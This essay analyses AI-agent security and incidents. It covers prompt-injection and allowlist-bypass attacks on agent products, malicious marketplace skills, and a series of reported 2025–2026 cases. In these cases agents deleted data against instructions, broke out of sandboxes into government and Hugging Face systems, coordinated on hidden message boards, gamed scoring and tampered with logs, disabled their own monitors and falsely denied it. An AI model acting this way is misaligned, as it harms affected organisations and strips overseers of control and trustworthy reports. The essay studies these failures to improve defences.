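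Two of the tools ran Python code, and the testers escaped from both. In one, they asked for code that would open a remote connection, and the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. In the other, a builder for custom tools, they did not need the model because the debugging screen ran any code the user supplied. The container behind these tools could contact any address on the internet. It held certificates and details of internal services, and it kept files from earlier runs, so one user might have read another's data. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they thought of the platform as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production.

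### The safeguards the developers had trusted

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what had been protecting the products. The GitHub team relied first on user approval. In its view, a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting lets an author include text that is hidden on the displayed page but present in the raw version the assistant reads, so the assistant acted on text the owner had not seen when approving. The approvers in Anthropic's study were tired, but even an owner who carefully read every visible word could have missed this attack.

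The GitHub team had also restricted the assistant to a list of permitted commands, with a second list of forbidden ones. This control was enforced but still failed, because it compared the text of a command with known patterns and did not limit what the command could do. Several common utilities on the permitted list can start other programs. A command that matched the permitted list also skipped the check against the forbidden list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. The team had drawn up the permitted list largely from commands the assistant used often in benchmark tests, which is a sensible way to keep the assistant useful but does not show whether the commands are safe.

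The third safeguard was the existing cloud infrastructure, which had hosted ordinary applications without trouble. An ordinary application offers a fixed set of functions, but an agent writes and runs new code in response to what it reads, so an outsider can in effect write scripts for a machine inside the network. The monitoring did not flag the attacks because the activity came from trusted internal services rather than a foreign address. The products also did not always log the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which would have helped investigators.

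Neither product had a coherent security model as defined earlier. Each safeguard depended on an assumption that the stated attacker could make false, or that had stopped being true when an agent was introduced. In both cases, a real sandbox with egress control would have contained most of the damage even if the injections had worked.

Two cases cannot show how common such flaws are. Eykholt and colleagues did not choose the products at random. Even if they had, breaking into two out of two would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with only about 22% of all products being vulnerable (0.22² is roughly 0.05). The paper gives no success rates and reports no retest after the developers received the findings. The tests do show that commercial development does not by itself ensure a sound security model, since one counterexample is enough to establish that. A competent team in a hurry could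 make the same mistakes, so I would be surprised if they were confined to these two products.

A buyer can rarely run such a test and must rely on what the developer discloses. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a public catalogue compiled by academic researchers from developers' documents and correspondence, covered 30 deployed agents and found that most developers share little about safety or evaluations. Without this information, a buyer cannot tell whether a product has been tested, although missing information is not evidence of a flaw.

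Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 to see whether matters had improved since 2025. They credit the developers with steadily adding layers of defence, mostly lists of permitted users, tools and devices. These lists can apply to the whole installation, an agent, a session or a tool, with complicated rules about which overrides which. An operator can easily write a policy that doesn't do what they intended, and an automated audit may miss the error because the policy is valid as written. The project's defences had also included formal verification of several components, but the repository with that work has been withdrawn and its details are unknown, so a firm should give it no weight.

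The reviewers were most concerned that OpenClaw usually ran with its owner's full privileges and could access its own program and settings. An injected instruction could in theory make it switch off its protections. They considered this risk inherent in letting an agent act as the user, so a patch would not remove it.

### Gateways within reach of the whole internet

An internet scan sends requests to a very large number of addresses and records which ones answer in a way that identifies the product. It doesn't need anyone's cooperation, so it avoids the selection problem of penetration tests, but it reveals only what is visible from outside each installation.

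The security-rating company SecurityScorecard ran the best-known scans of OpenClaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives its count as 40,214 installations on 28,663 internet addresses, and rising. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports a much higher figure from the same company's research team. The two figures appear to be readings of the same rising count at different times, so they can't be added together and neither independently confirms the other.

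Even a precise count of installations would not show how many firms use OpenClaw. There were about 1.4 installations for every address in the smaller figure, and one enthusiast can run several. Some of the growth must have come from new users, but a running total can also grow when the scanner is updated to recognise more versions, or when an installation moves to a new address and is counted twice. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in early February that the installations were heavily concentrated at cloud and hosting companies, which suggested that people were reusing the same insecure set-up. That would fit with OpenClaw's container images, which listen on the network by default.

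A stranger can contact an exposed gateway, but can take it over only if it has no authentication, they guess or steal a credential, or they exploit a flaw. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 installations (1.4%) to earlier breach activity and 1,493 (3.7%) to known vulnerabilities. The first figure is closer to a count of compromises, but a link to a past breach does not show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. If the address belongs to a hosting company, the breach may have involved a previous customer who used it.

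The company also described 63% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable. That would be about 25,000 of the 40,214, or 17 times as many as it linked to known vulnerabilities, so the two figures must come from different tests or different totals.

Exposure still matters, because it removes an obstacle for attackers and criminals can run the same scan. But a low count of exposed agents would do little to reassure the firm with the invoice agent, since the supplier's email would reach that agent even if it had no open port.

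The counts are also old, dating from about the time OpenClaw's developers began to tighten access to the gateway and well before version 2.0. A scan today would have to separate gateways that only respond to a connection from those that give access to unauthorised users. A firm can get a more useful number by scanning its own addresses, and it can also find out who owns each installation there and what the installation can reach.

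### Counting vulnerabilities

By late April 2026, OpenClaw had more than 400 published vulnerabilities, though it was less than six months old. Some were serious, including one, cited by Eykholt and colleagues, that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click.

A count of published vulnerabilities partly measures scrutiny, because a vulnerability is counted only after somebody has found and published it. OpenClaw's code is public and very popular, and a researcher who finds a flaw in it can expect attention. The two products that IBM tested may have had no published agent vulnerabilities, yet the testers were able to run code on both products' servers. A rising count can mean that a product is getting worse, that more people are examining it, or that its developers have become more willing to publish vulnerabilities.

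The total also leaves out much of what a firm should worry about. OpenClaw's developers close reports of prompt injection unless the attack crosses one of their boundaries, so the bookkeeper's stolen reconciliation would not be counted. The agent's ability to alter its own settings would not be counted either. A firm comparing versions or suppliers can learn more from how many serious flaws affect the configuration it uses, how long each took to fix, and how quickly its own machines received the fix.

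### Malicious skills: more of them, but a smaller share

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes an audit of every skill on the ClawHub marketplace. An OpenClaw agent did much of the work, and a researcher checked each finding. They classed 341 of the 2,857 skills (12%) as malicious. By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, of which 824 (less than 8%) were malicious.

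The growing number of malicious skills shows that attackers had not given up, while the falling share means that a skill picked at random had become less likely to be malicious. But people do not pick skills at random. A single popular malicious skill could do more harm than 300 that nobody downloads, and neither figure measures how often people installed these skills.

Koi attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills to what appears to be one campaign, which uploaded the same few kinds of skill under many names, such as dozens of wallet trackers that differ only in a random suffix. Most of the lures were for hobbyists and cryptocurrency traders, but seventeen offered to connect the agent to Gmail, calendars and shared drives, which is what an office worker would look for.

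In the main campaign, the skill's documentation listed a "prerequisite" for the user to install first. On a Mac, the user had to paste a script into the terminal, and the script downloaded a program that steals passwords, browser data and files. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* likewise describes attackers who registered as ClawHub developers, uploaded skills in bulk and tricked users into downloading malware. If an employee follows such instructions on a laptop, the malware runs outside the agent's sandbox, where none of the controls on the agent apply. The firm also needs ordinary protection on the laptop, or a rule that staff can install only skills from its own registry.

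A few skills attacked from inside the agent. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website. An egress control would have blocked this. Two others worked as advertised but had a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code, where a hurried reviewer would probably miss it.

Other counts differ because researchers used different samples. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed from the platform's first few weeks were malicious. Koi's 12% covers the whole marketplace on a slightly different date, so the two figures are not far apart. Koi had a reason to publicise a large number, because it sells scanning for such packages and used the findings to launch a free tool. But it also named every malicious skill from the first audit, so others could check its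 work.

### Agents that staff connect on their own

Such scans miss agents that employees create inside software the firm has approved. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports on Nudge Security's research into agents built in customer databases and project trackers. These agents often run on an employee's credentials and bypass the usual controls.

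A salesperson might, for example, build an agent inside the firm's customer database to send follow-up emails. This installs nothing new on the laptop, so the software that monitors laptops does not detect it. The agent acts through the salesperson's account, so the identity system records a known employee using a permitted application. The agent cannot be reached from the internet, so an internet scan does not find it. Blocking OpenClaw on every machine would not affect this agent.

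The firm's best chance of finding it is in the application itself, which may list the agents and connections that each user has created. Many firms lack a complete list of even the agents they know about. IT Finanzmagazin's *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten* (2026) reports a survey by the software company ServiceNow in which 59% of security teams in Germany said they had a full and current inventory of their agents in production. The true share may be lower, because a team can believe its inventory is complete when it lacks agents the team doesn't know about.

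Estimates of how widely firms use agents vary with the method. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports on a survey by the research firm EMA, in which nearly 46% of respondents said they were already scaling agents across several departments. *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption*, by the security company Snyk, instead analysed the code of more than 500 organisations that adopted Snyk's AI discovery tool early, and found that one in five had agent frameworks or tool servers in production. Code analysis does not depend on respondents' memory or optimism, but it would miss agents that exist only as a setting in another company's software, such as a salesperson's agent.

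### What security chiefs report

The most alarming numbers come from surveys. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reports that 88% of UK firms in ServiceNow's October poll of cybersecurity leaders had experienced such an incident in the past year. The figure was 92% in both Germany and India, and Jagran's *भारतीय कंपनियों पर मंडरा रहा नया खतरा* (2026) puts the Indian sample at 500 heads of security.

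Three weeks after the UK figure was published, the agent-management company Gravitee published a much lower one. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that 52% of 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US had experienced an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past 12 months. Two other surveys covered something broader than incidents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on research by EMA, and *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company Trellix.

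| Sponsor or researcher | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, UK | Cybersecurity leaders | An "agentic security incident" in the past year | 88% |
| ServiceNow, India | 500 heads of security | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 92% |
| Gravitee, UK and US | 900 senior technology leaders | An agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year | 52% |
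| EMA | Enterprises | Agents acting beyond their intended scope | 65% |
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs | Insider risk from agents | 95% |

The surveys reported incident rates of 88% and 52% three weeks apart because they asked different people different questions, not because the real rate fell. A head of security hears about more incidents than a general technology leader, and may apply the word "incident" more widely. "Agentic security incident" could cover a stolen customer database, a blocked injection, or an agent that opened the wrong folder and did no harm. An agent can exceed its scope without breaching security, and "insider risk" can exist without anything having happened. A firm reading any of these figures should ask for the question's wording and the definition given to respondents.

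Survey answers are sometimes inconsistent, both within and between surveys. In Gravitee's survey, 58% of respondents said they had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, but only 52% had experienced one. The revocations may cover a longer period, or some respondents may have answered loosely. Trellix found that detection and response took 15 hours on average, while ServiceNow found that only 36% of UK respondents could contain an incident within 24 hours. If the other 64% all took at least a day, the average would be at least about 15.4 hours, even if the 36% finished instantly. The two samples differ, so the figures do not strictly contradict each other, but at least one probably reflects guesswork.

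Survey respondents may have to guess about incidents involving their agents. Pogorelec (2026) reports a Palo Alto Networks finding that 40% of organisations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions. In Gravitee's survey, only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. A firm that cannot do this may miss a quiet theft or blame an agent for an employee's error. Financial services firms had comparatively strong controls in the same survey, but also the highest share of firms with incidents, at 66%. They may attract more attacks or run riskier agents, but they may also notice more incidents. Reported incident rates depend partly on how well firms detect incidents, just as vulnerability counts depend partly on how hard people look for vulnerabilities.

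All the sponsors sell products that a worried respondent might buy. ServiceNow and Gravitee sell software for managing agents, and Trellix sells security products. This affects which questions get asked and which answers become headlines, though it does not make the numbers false. In an earlier Gravitee survey of 750 IT executives and practitioners, conducted in December 2025, about half of agents appeared to be ungoverned. CSO Online reported this finding under the headline *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), although lacking oversight is different from going rogue.

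The surveys are more convincing on controls than on incidents. Whether a firm can revoke an agent's access within an hour is a question with a fairly definite answer, and most respondents would prefer to say yes, but only 6% of Gravitee's respondents said they could. Just 17% gave every agent its own identity, and fewer than one in ten had formally made someone responsible for what the agents do. ServiceNow's results for India are similar. Half the security chiefs described their arrangements for agents as established, but only 19% of firms had named one accountable person and 18% could monitor all their agents in one place. The exact percentages are uncertain, but only a very large error could turn 6% into a majority.

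### Why a rate is worth more than a count

The share of firms with an incident says very little about how risky an agent is, because a firm with one minor incident counts the same as a firm with a thousand serious ones. It also rises automatically as firms run more agents. If incidents happen independently, at an average of *m* per firm each year, the share of firms with at least one is

1 − e^(−*m*)

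A share of 92%, as in Germany, corresponds to *m* ≈ 2.5, and Gravitee's 52% to about 0.7. These are minimum values because firms differ from one another, which pushes the true average higher.

Most of the German firms ran at least 100 agents, and 29% ran more than 1,000. Suppose a firm has 500 agents that each complete 20 tasks on each of 250 working days. It completes 2.5 million tasks a year, so 2.5 incidents would be one per million tasks. Nine in ten firms could therefore be hit in a year when the rate was one incident per million tasks. If a firm's agents completed only 25,000 tasks, the same 2.5 incidents would be one per 10,000, a rate 100 times higher, but both firms would look the same in a survey of firms.

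An incident rate per task or session lets a firm compare one version of an agent with the next, or estimate the effect of doubling the number of agents. The firm can also multiply the rate by its own volume of work and the average loss per incident to get an expected annual cost. It can't do this with the count of 135,000 gateways or the figure of 88% of firms. The laboratory rates are per attack, and no firm knows how many attacks it will receive. A rate from real use already reflects how often the agents were attacked.

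Anyone reporting a rate of harmful actions needs to define what counts as harmful, because an average that mixes misfiled emails with misdirected payments is nearly useless. They also need to estimate how many harmful actions the monitoring misses. The rate should come from work similar to what the agent will do, since a million sessions of fixing code reveal little about paying suppliers. A rate measured in a period without determined attackers may not hold once they arrive.

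Providers that run the harness are best placed to publish these figures, because they hold logs of every tool call across many customers. They could report confirmed harmful actions per million sessions, by severity and type of task, with the monitor's estimated miss rate. Providers can calculate rates from real use, as Anthropic did for how often Claude Code users accept approval requests, although that rate does not measure harm.

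A firm can start with its own records. For the invoice agent, it could track the number of invoices processed, payments held and payments that turned out to be wrong, and the share of wrong payments that the controls caught. After 20,000 invoices, the firm would learn more about this agent from those four numbers than from any of the surveys.

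## Reported incidents and what failed in each

A firm that has just begun to keep such records will have few incidents of its own to study, so it has to learn from incidents elsewhere. Unlike a survey percentage, a good case report shows which control failed, who noticed and how long that took.

The cases differ most in whether anybody meant harm. In an attack, a person sets out to misuse the agent. In overreach, the agent goes beyond its task or authority while trying to finish a job it was legitimately given, as in OpenAI's example of the unrequested subscription renewal. Most of the experiments described so far concern attackers, but most of the well-documented incidents of 2026 involved no attacker. Several of those incidents arose in laboratory evaluations, where developers test models with fewer safeguards than customers get.

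### A deleted inbox and a deleted database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until told. Yue wrote on X that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the earlier conversation to fit the model's input limit, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting mail. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it continued, and Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it.

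Nothing enforced the instruction to wait, and the mail service accepted each deletion as Yue's own. A mail tool that could move messages but not delete them would have prevented the deletions whatever the model did. Yue also had no way to stop the agent remotely, and noticed the deletions in time to save some messages only by watching the agent work.

An earlier case, in July 2025, involved a small business. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin wrote in public posts that he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway and told him that nobody could restore it, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would automatically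 keep development databases separate from live ones. This replaced an instruction the agent could ignore with an enforced control, which Replit could have introduced before the deletion. After an incident, a firm should also check the affected system directly, because the agent's account of the damage may be wrong.

### Four Australian agencies

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was trying to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When it could not find the figures, it broke into the Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model ran commands there, took internal files and login credentials, and left files of its own behind.

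OpenAI's models also accessed data at two other agencies using credentials the agencies had left exposed. They took system settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and survey totals from Victoria's health department. At a fourth body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to get around access controls, though what they downloaded appears to have been public. OpenAI says the models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

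Nobody had asked for a break-in, and an analyst at any firm might give an agent a similar question. However, the model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, which made the setting less typical.

Most of the political anger concerned the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

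| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
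| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face incident in July had prompted it to search billions of old training and evaluation runs. It then took 29 days to notify the agency, and sent the email at 2.42 in the morning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not hear about the break-in until 24 September. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of it.

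The first notice was also incomplete or wrong. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but according to Stanciuc's account, published 19 days later, the model took some. An organisation that receives such a notice should replace any credentials the agent could have reached, without waiting for the investigation to establish whether it took them.

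### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

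At OpenAI's request, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat. They also tried to tamper with logs. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not make the check they were trying to get past.

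For OpenAI, this was overreach, because no person had directed the agents at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team had to treat it as an attack and respond as it would to any intruder. Firms need to plan for both situations, because even a firm that never runs an agent can be attacked by someone else's.

The isolation was an enforced control, and it failed because of previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes could reach. OpenAI had other safeguards that it applied to its products but not to these tests. Afterwards it measured what they might have done:

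- With the harness and system prompt of the public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100.
- The automated reviewer that checks agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.
- The monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

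These estimates probably overstate the safeguards' effectiveness somewhat. OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and a monitor tends to do well on the cases used to develop it. All three safeguards also depend on a model's judgement. Even so, a day's warning would have been much better than what happened.

OpenAI's staff had seen early signs in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, the security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally wiped the message board. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' communication was, so they let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. The alert that exposed the incident came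 on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access and eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced a break-in on 16 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that the threat had been contained, and the FBI alerted, well before OpenAI noticed.

Somebody had already detected the problem in May, but OpenAI had no rule for escalating it to someone with the authority to stop the tests. A better detector would therefore not have fixed the failure. Under a rule OpenAI has since written for its most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

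One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's system because it judged that it wasn't authorised to. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code. If an agent can accept approval from any text it reads, a colleague's agent can approve a payment as easily as the finance director can. An approval service that identifies the approver and issues the permission itself prevents this. Some agents refused to take part, but a firm can't rely on its own agents to do the same.

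### Anthropic's misconfigured tests and the false police tip

Anthropic had a similar incident to OpenAI's. At the end of July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models including Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models reached those systems without breaking out of it. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

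The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search found four cases, all in evaluations built by one partner. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

A mistaken belief does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic replayed one transcript after changing it to make it clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic still thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack. It also says that the models stuck to the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. That seems a fair reading of these cases, but it is less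 reassuring about milder kinds of overreach.

Anthropic disclosed some of those in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Fortune and The Business Times report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

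That suspension is an enforced control, but a broad one. A firm whose agent has to use suppliers' websites can't do the same, but it could let the agent read those sites freely and hold every form submission until an automated rule or a person has checked it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower measure that Anthropic uses for its own tests, a classifier meant to detect a model trying to escape its environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the software blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier may miss some attempts. Anthropic also searched recent transcripts from its own sandboxes and found no escapes, but it did find misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to harm outside the sandboxes.

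### Agents that switched off their monitoring

The cases most like everyday business use came from OpenAI's own programmers. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs in October, neither of which was an evaluation. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring off.

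ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) likewise describes agents weakening the monitoring while doing assigned tasks. In the first incident, the agent may have innocently misread the instruction about chat messages, taking "send no messages" to cover alerts. The false denial is harder to explain as a misreading. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade oversight, and says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

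A firm can act without knowing the cause. The agents could change their own monitoring, which a separate control layer is meant to prevent. The invoice agent's log should belong to a service that the agent's account can write to but not configure, and a second system should raise an alarm when the log stops receiving entries. An agent with a real reason to silence an alert can ask someone to do it.

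### Binance's own AI tool

In the most expensive case, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The Record reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance.

The $6.3 billion loss should not be attributed entirely to an AI agent. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post, argues that only the tool was new and that none of the other steps needed AI. The thieves might have found another route without it. But an intruder who controls an internal AI tool gains whatever access its owner has granted it. A firm can reduce the danger by denying such a tool any access that could move customers' money without independent approval.

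### The cases side by side

| Case | Attacker | Who ran the agent | Failed or missing control | Time until the operator noticed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted inbox, February 2026 | None | An individual | Enforced approval; remote stop | Minutes | Deleted mail |
| Deleted database, July 2025 | None | Replit's platform, for a small business | Separation from live data | Soon afterwards | Lost records, later restored |
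| Australian agencies, June 2026 | None | OpenAI, in a laboratory | Product safeguards; timely alert | 54 days for the Medicare portal | Non-public files taken |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None | OpenAI, in a laboratory | Isolation; monitoring; escalation | 8 days from the first code run there | Servers compromised, private data taken |
| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed July 2026 | None | Anthropic and a partner, in a laboratory | Network isolation | Found in a later review | Real systems attacked |
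| False police tip, July 2026 | None | Anthropic, internally | Limit on submissions to live sites | About two months, including reporting | A false tip, marked as spam |
| Monitoring switched off, October 2026 | None | OpenAI, in everyday coding | Monitoring beyond the agent's reach | 17 days at most | Work left unmonitored |
| Binance, October 2026 | Yes | Binance, in business use | Control over who directs the tool | Unclear | Part of a $6.3 billion theft |

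Detection times varied greatly, and were shortest in the two cases where a person was using the agent at the time. The times are not strictly comparable, because some are counted from the first harmful act and others measure the time between the act and a public report.

### Controls that overreach passes by

An injection classifier would have found nothing in most of these cases, because no email or web page contained an attacker's instruction. Pairing codes and lists of permitted senders would not have helped either, since everyone giving orders was authorised to do so. Tracking where data came from also leaves a gap. CaMeL protects the plan a model makes in response to the user's request, but that plan can itself go beyond what the user asked for. If a model responds to a question about skin medicines by planning a break-in, every step in that plan comes from a trusted source.

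Limits on what an agent can do work against both injected instructions and the model's own overreach. An egress proxy that allowed only the published pages of a few statistics sites would have blocked the Medicare break-in whether the idea came from an attacker or from the model. A payment limit also applies regardless of why the agent tries to pay. Automated reviewers such as Claude Code's look for overreach directly, though they miss some of it. A firm that spends its whole security budget on detecting injections should move some of it to limiting which actions the agent can complete.

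Agents also seem most likely to overreach when something blocks them from finishing a task. The agent in the Medicare case could not find the figures it was looking for. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic's models mostly overreached by working around a restriction.

This is awkward for managed deployment, which relies on blocking some of the agent's actions. A blocked agent may try another route, which is usually welcome, as when a coding agent finds a safer command. But any block may also lead the agent to work around the restriction, so a firm needs to control every route to the effect it wants to prevent and give the agent an acceptable way to fail. For example, the invoice agent's task should count as complete if it reports that it could not match an invoice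 and explains why. OpenAI has come to a similar view and is training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

A firm can test for this before deployment without a team of attackers. It can ask the agent for a figure that does not exist, or to pay an invoice with no purchase order, and watch what it tries next. It can also press the stop button from a phone and check that switching off an alert triggers another alert.

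### Strong security teams and incomplete coverage

An ordinary firm might doubt that central control is worth paying for if OpenAI, Anthropic and Binance could not contain their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many capable security engineers, and Binance has an enormous amount of money to protect.

The laboratory cases support that doubt less than they appear to. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do, and had set them tasks that involved breaking into software. A firm with a commercial agent that reads invoices is not in that position. Anthropic's security tests failed because of a mix-up about who had disconnected the internet, which a tester could have caught by trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox. Controls in these cases were absent or wrongly configured, so the cases don't show what happens when a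 firm applies all of them.

The October cases support it better, because OpenAI's agents were doing ordinary work and the company had monitors in place. As in the Hugging Face case, the failure was in coverage. OpenAI had effective monitors that did not run on some evaluations, and an agent could remove the monitors on coding work. A strong security team can build a good control and still leave it off in places that nobody thinks of as production. Ordinary firms have such places too, including test environments with real customer data, one-off scripts, and agents that staff build inside other software. Managed deployment protects a firm only in the agents and environments it covers, so for most firms an accurate list of them is probably more useful than another detector.

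Shared responsibility creates its own gaps. Anthropic and its partner seem to have understood the test environment's setup differently, and a firm with a hybrid deployment can easily have the same misunderstanding with its provider. The contract or configuration record should name who blocks outbound traffic, and that party should show the other a test result.

### Late detection and the case for central logs

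Central logs are the best argument for managed deployment. They let OpenAI search billions of old runs for behaviour it had not known to look for in June, and let Anthropic search 481 million transcripts. Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. If a hobbyist's OpenClaw agent had done the same thing from a laptop that clears its logs at every restart, quite possibly nobody would ever have found out.

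Logs have to be stored where the agents can't reach them, as the tampering attempts in July show. Outside investigators also need access to enough of the logs. METR reports that OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out gaps in the earlier set.

But a log can't limit the damage until someone reads it. The invoice agent can pay out almost £20,000 a day. If a dishonest supplier exploited it every day and the firm took 54 days to notice, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, the loss could approach £1.1 million. The total loss depends on both the daily limit and how long the firm takes to detect the fraud. The firm could add a monthly limit, reconcile payments with deliveries each evening, or preferably do both.

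When an outside provider runs the harness, waiting for it to report an incident adds further delay. A firm's contract should specify how quickly the provider must report an incident, to which address, and with what evidence. The firm should also make sure that somebody reads the mail sent to that address. Services Australia took nearly 36 hours to see an email about a break-in at its own portal, even though a team checked the inbox daily.

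### Missing denominators and selective disclosure

A firm cannot estimate how likely an incident is from a collection of cases, because case reports leave out the tasks that went well. Anthropic's search found four cases in 481 million transcripts, but treating that as a rate of about one in 120 million would be very misleading. Most of those runs presumably took place in environments with no accidental connection to the internet, so they could not have produced such a case. A more useful rate would count only runs in the misconfigured environments, which must be far fewer, but it would still omit any cases the search did not recognise.

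As with published vulnerabilities, the number of known incidents rises when people look for them. OpenAI found the Australian cases because the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to search its records, so a company that never searches will appear to have had fewer incidents. Two AI developers account for most of the cases here, partly because they keep extensive logs and have lately been under pressure to publish what they find. An accountancy practice whose agent sent a tax return to the wrong client has much less reason to announce it. The scarcity of detailed cases from ordinary firms is therefore poor evidence that their agents behave well.

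Companies choose what to disclose even when they bring in outside reviewers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the early signs in May and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI covered both in its own report, but for these events the public has to rely on the company's account of its own mistakes.

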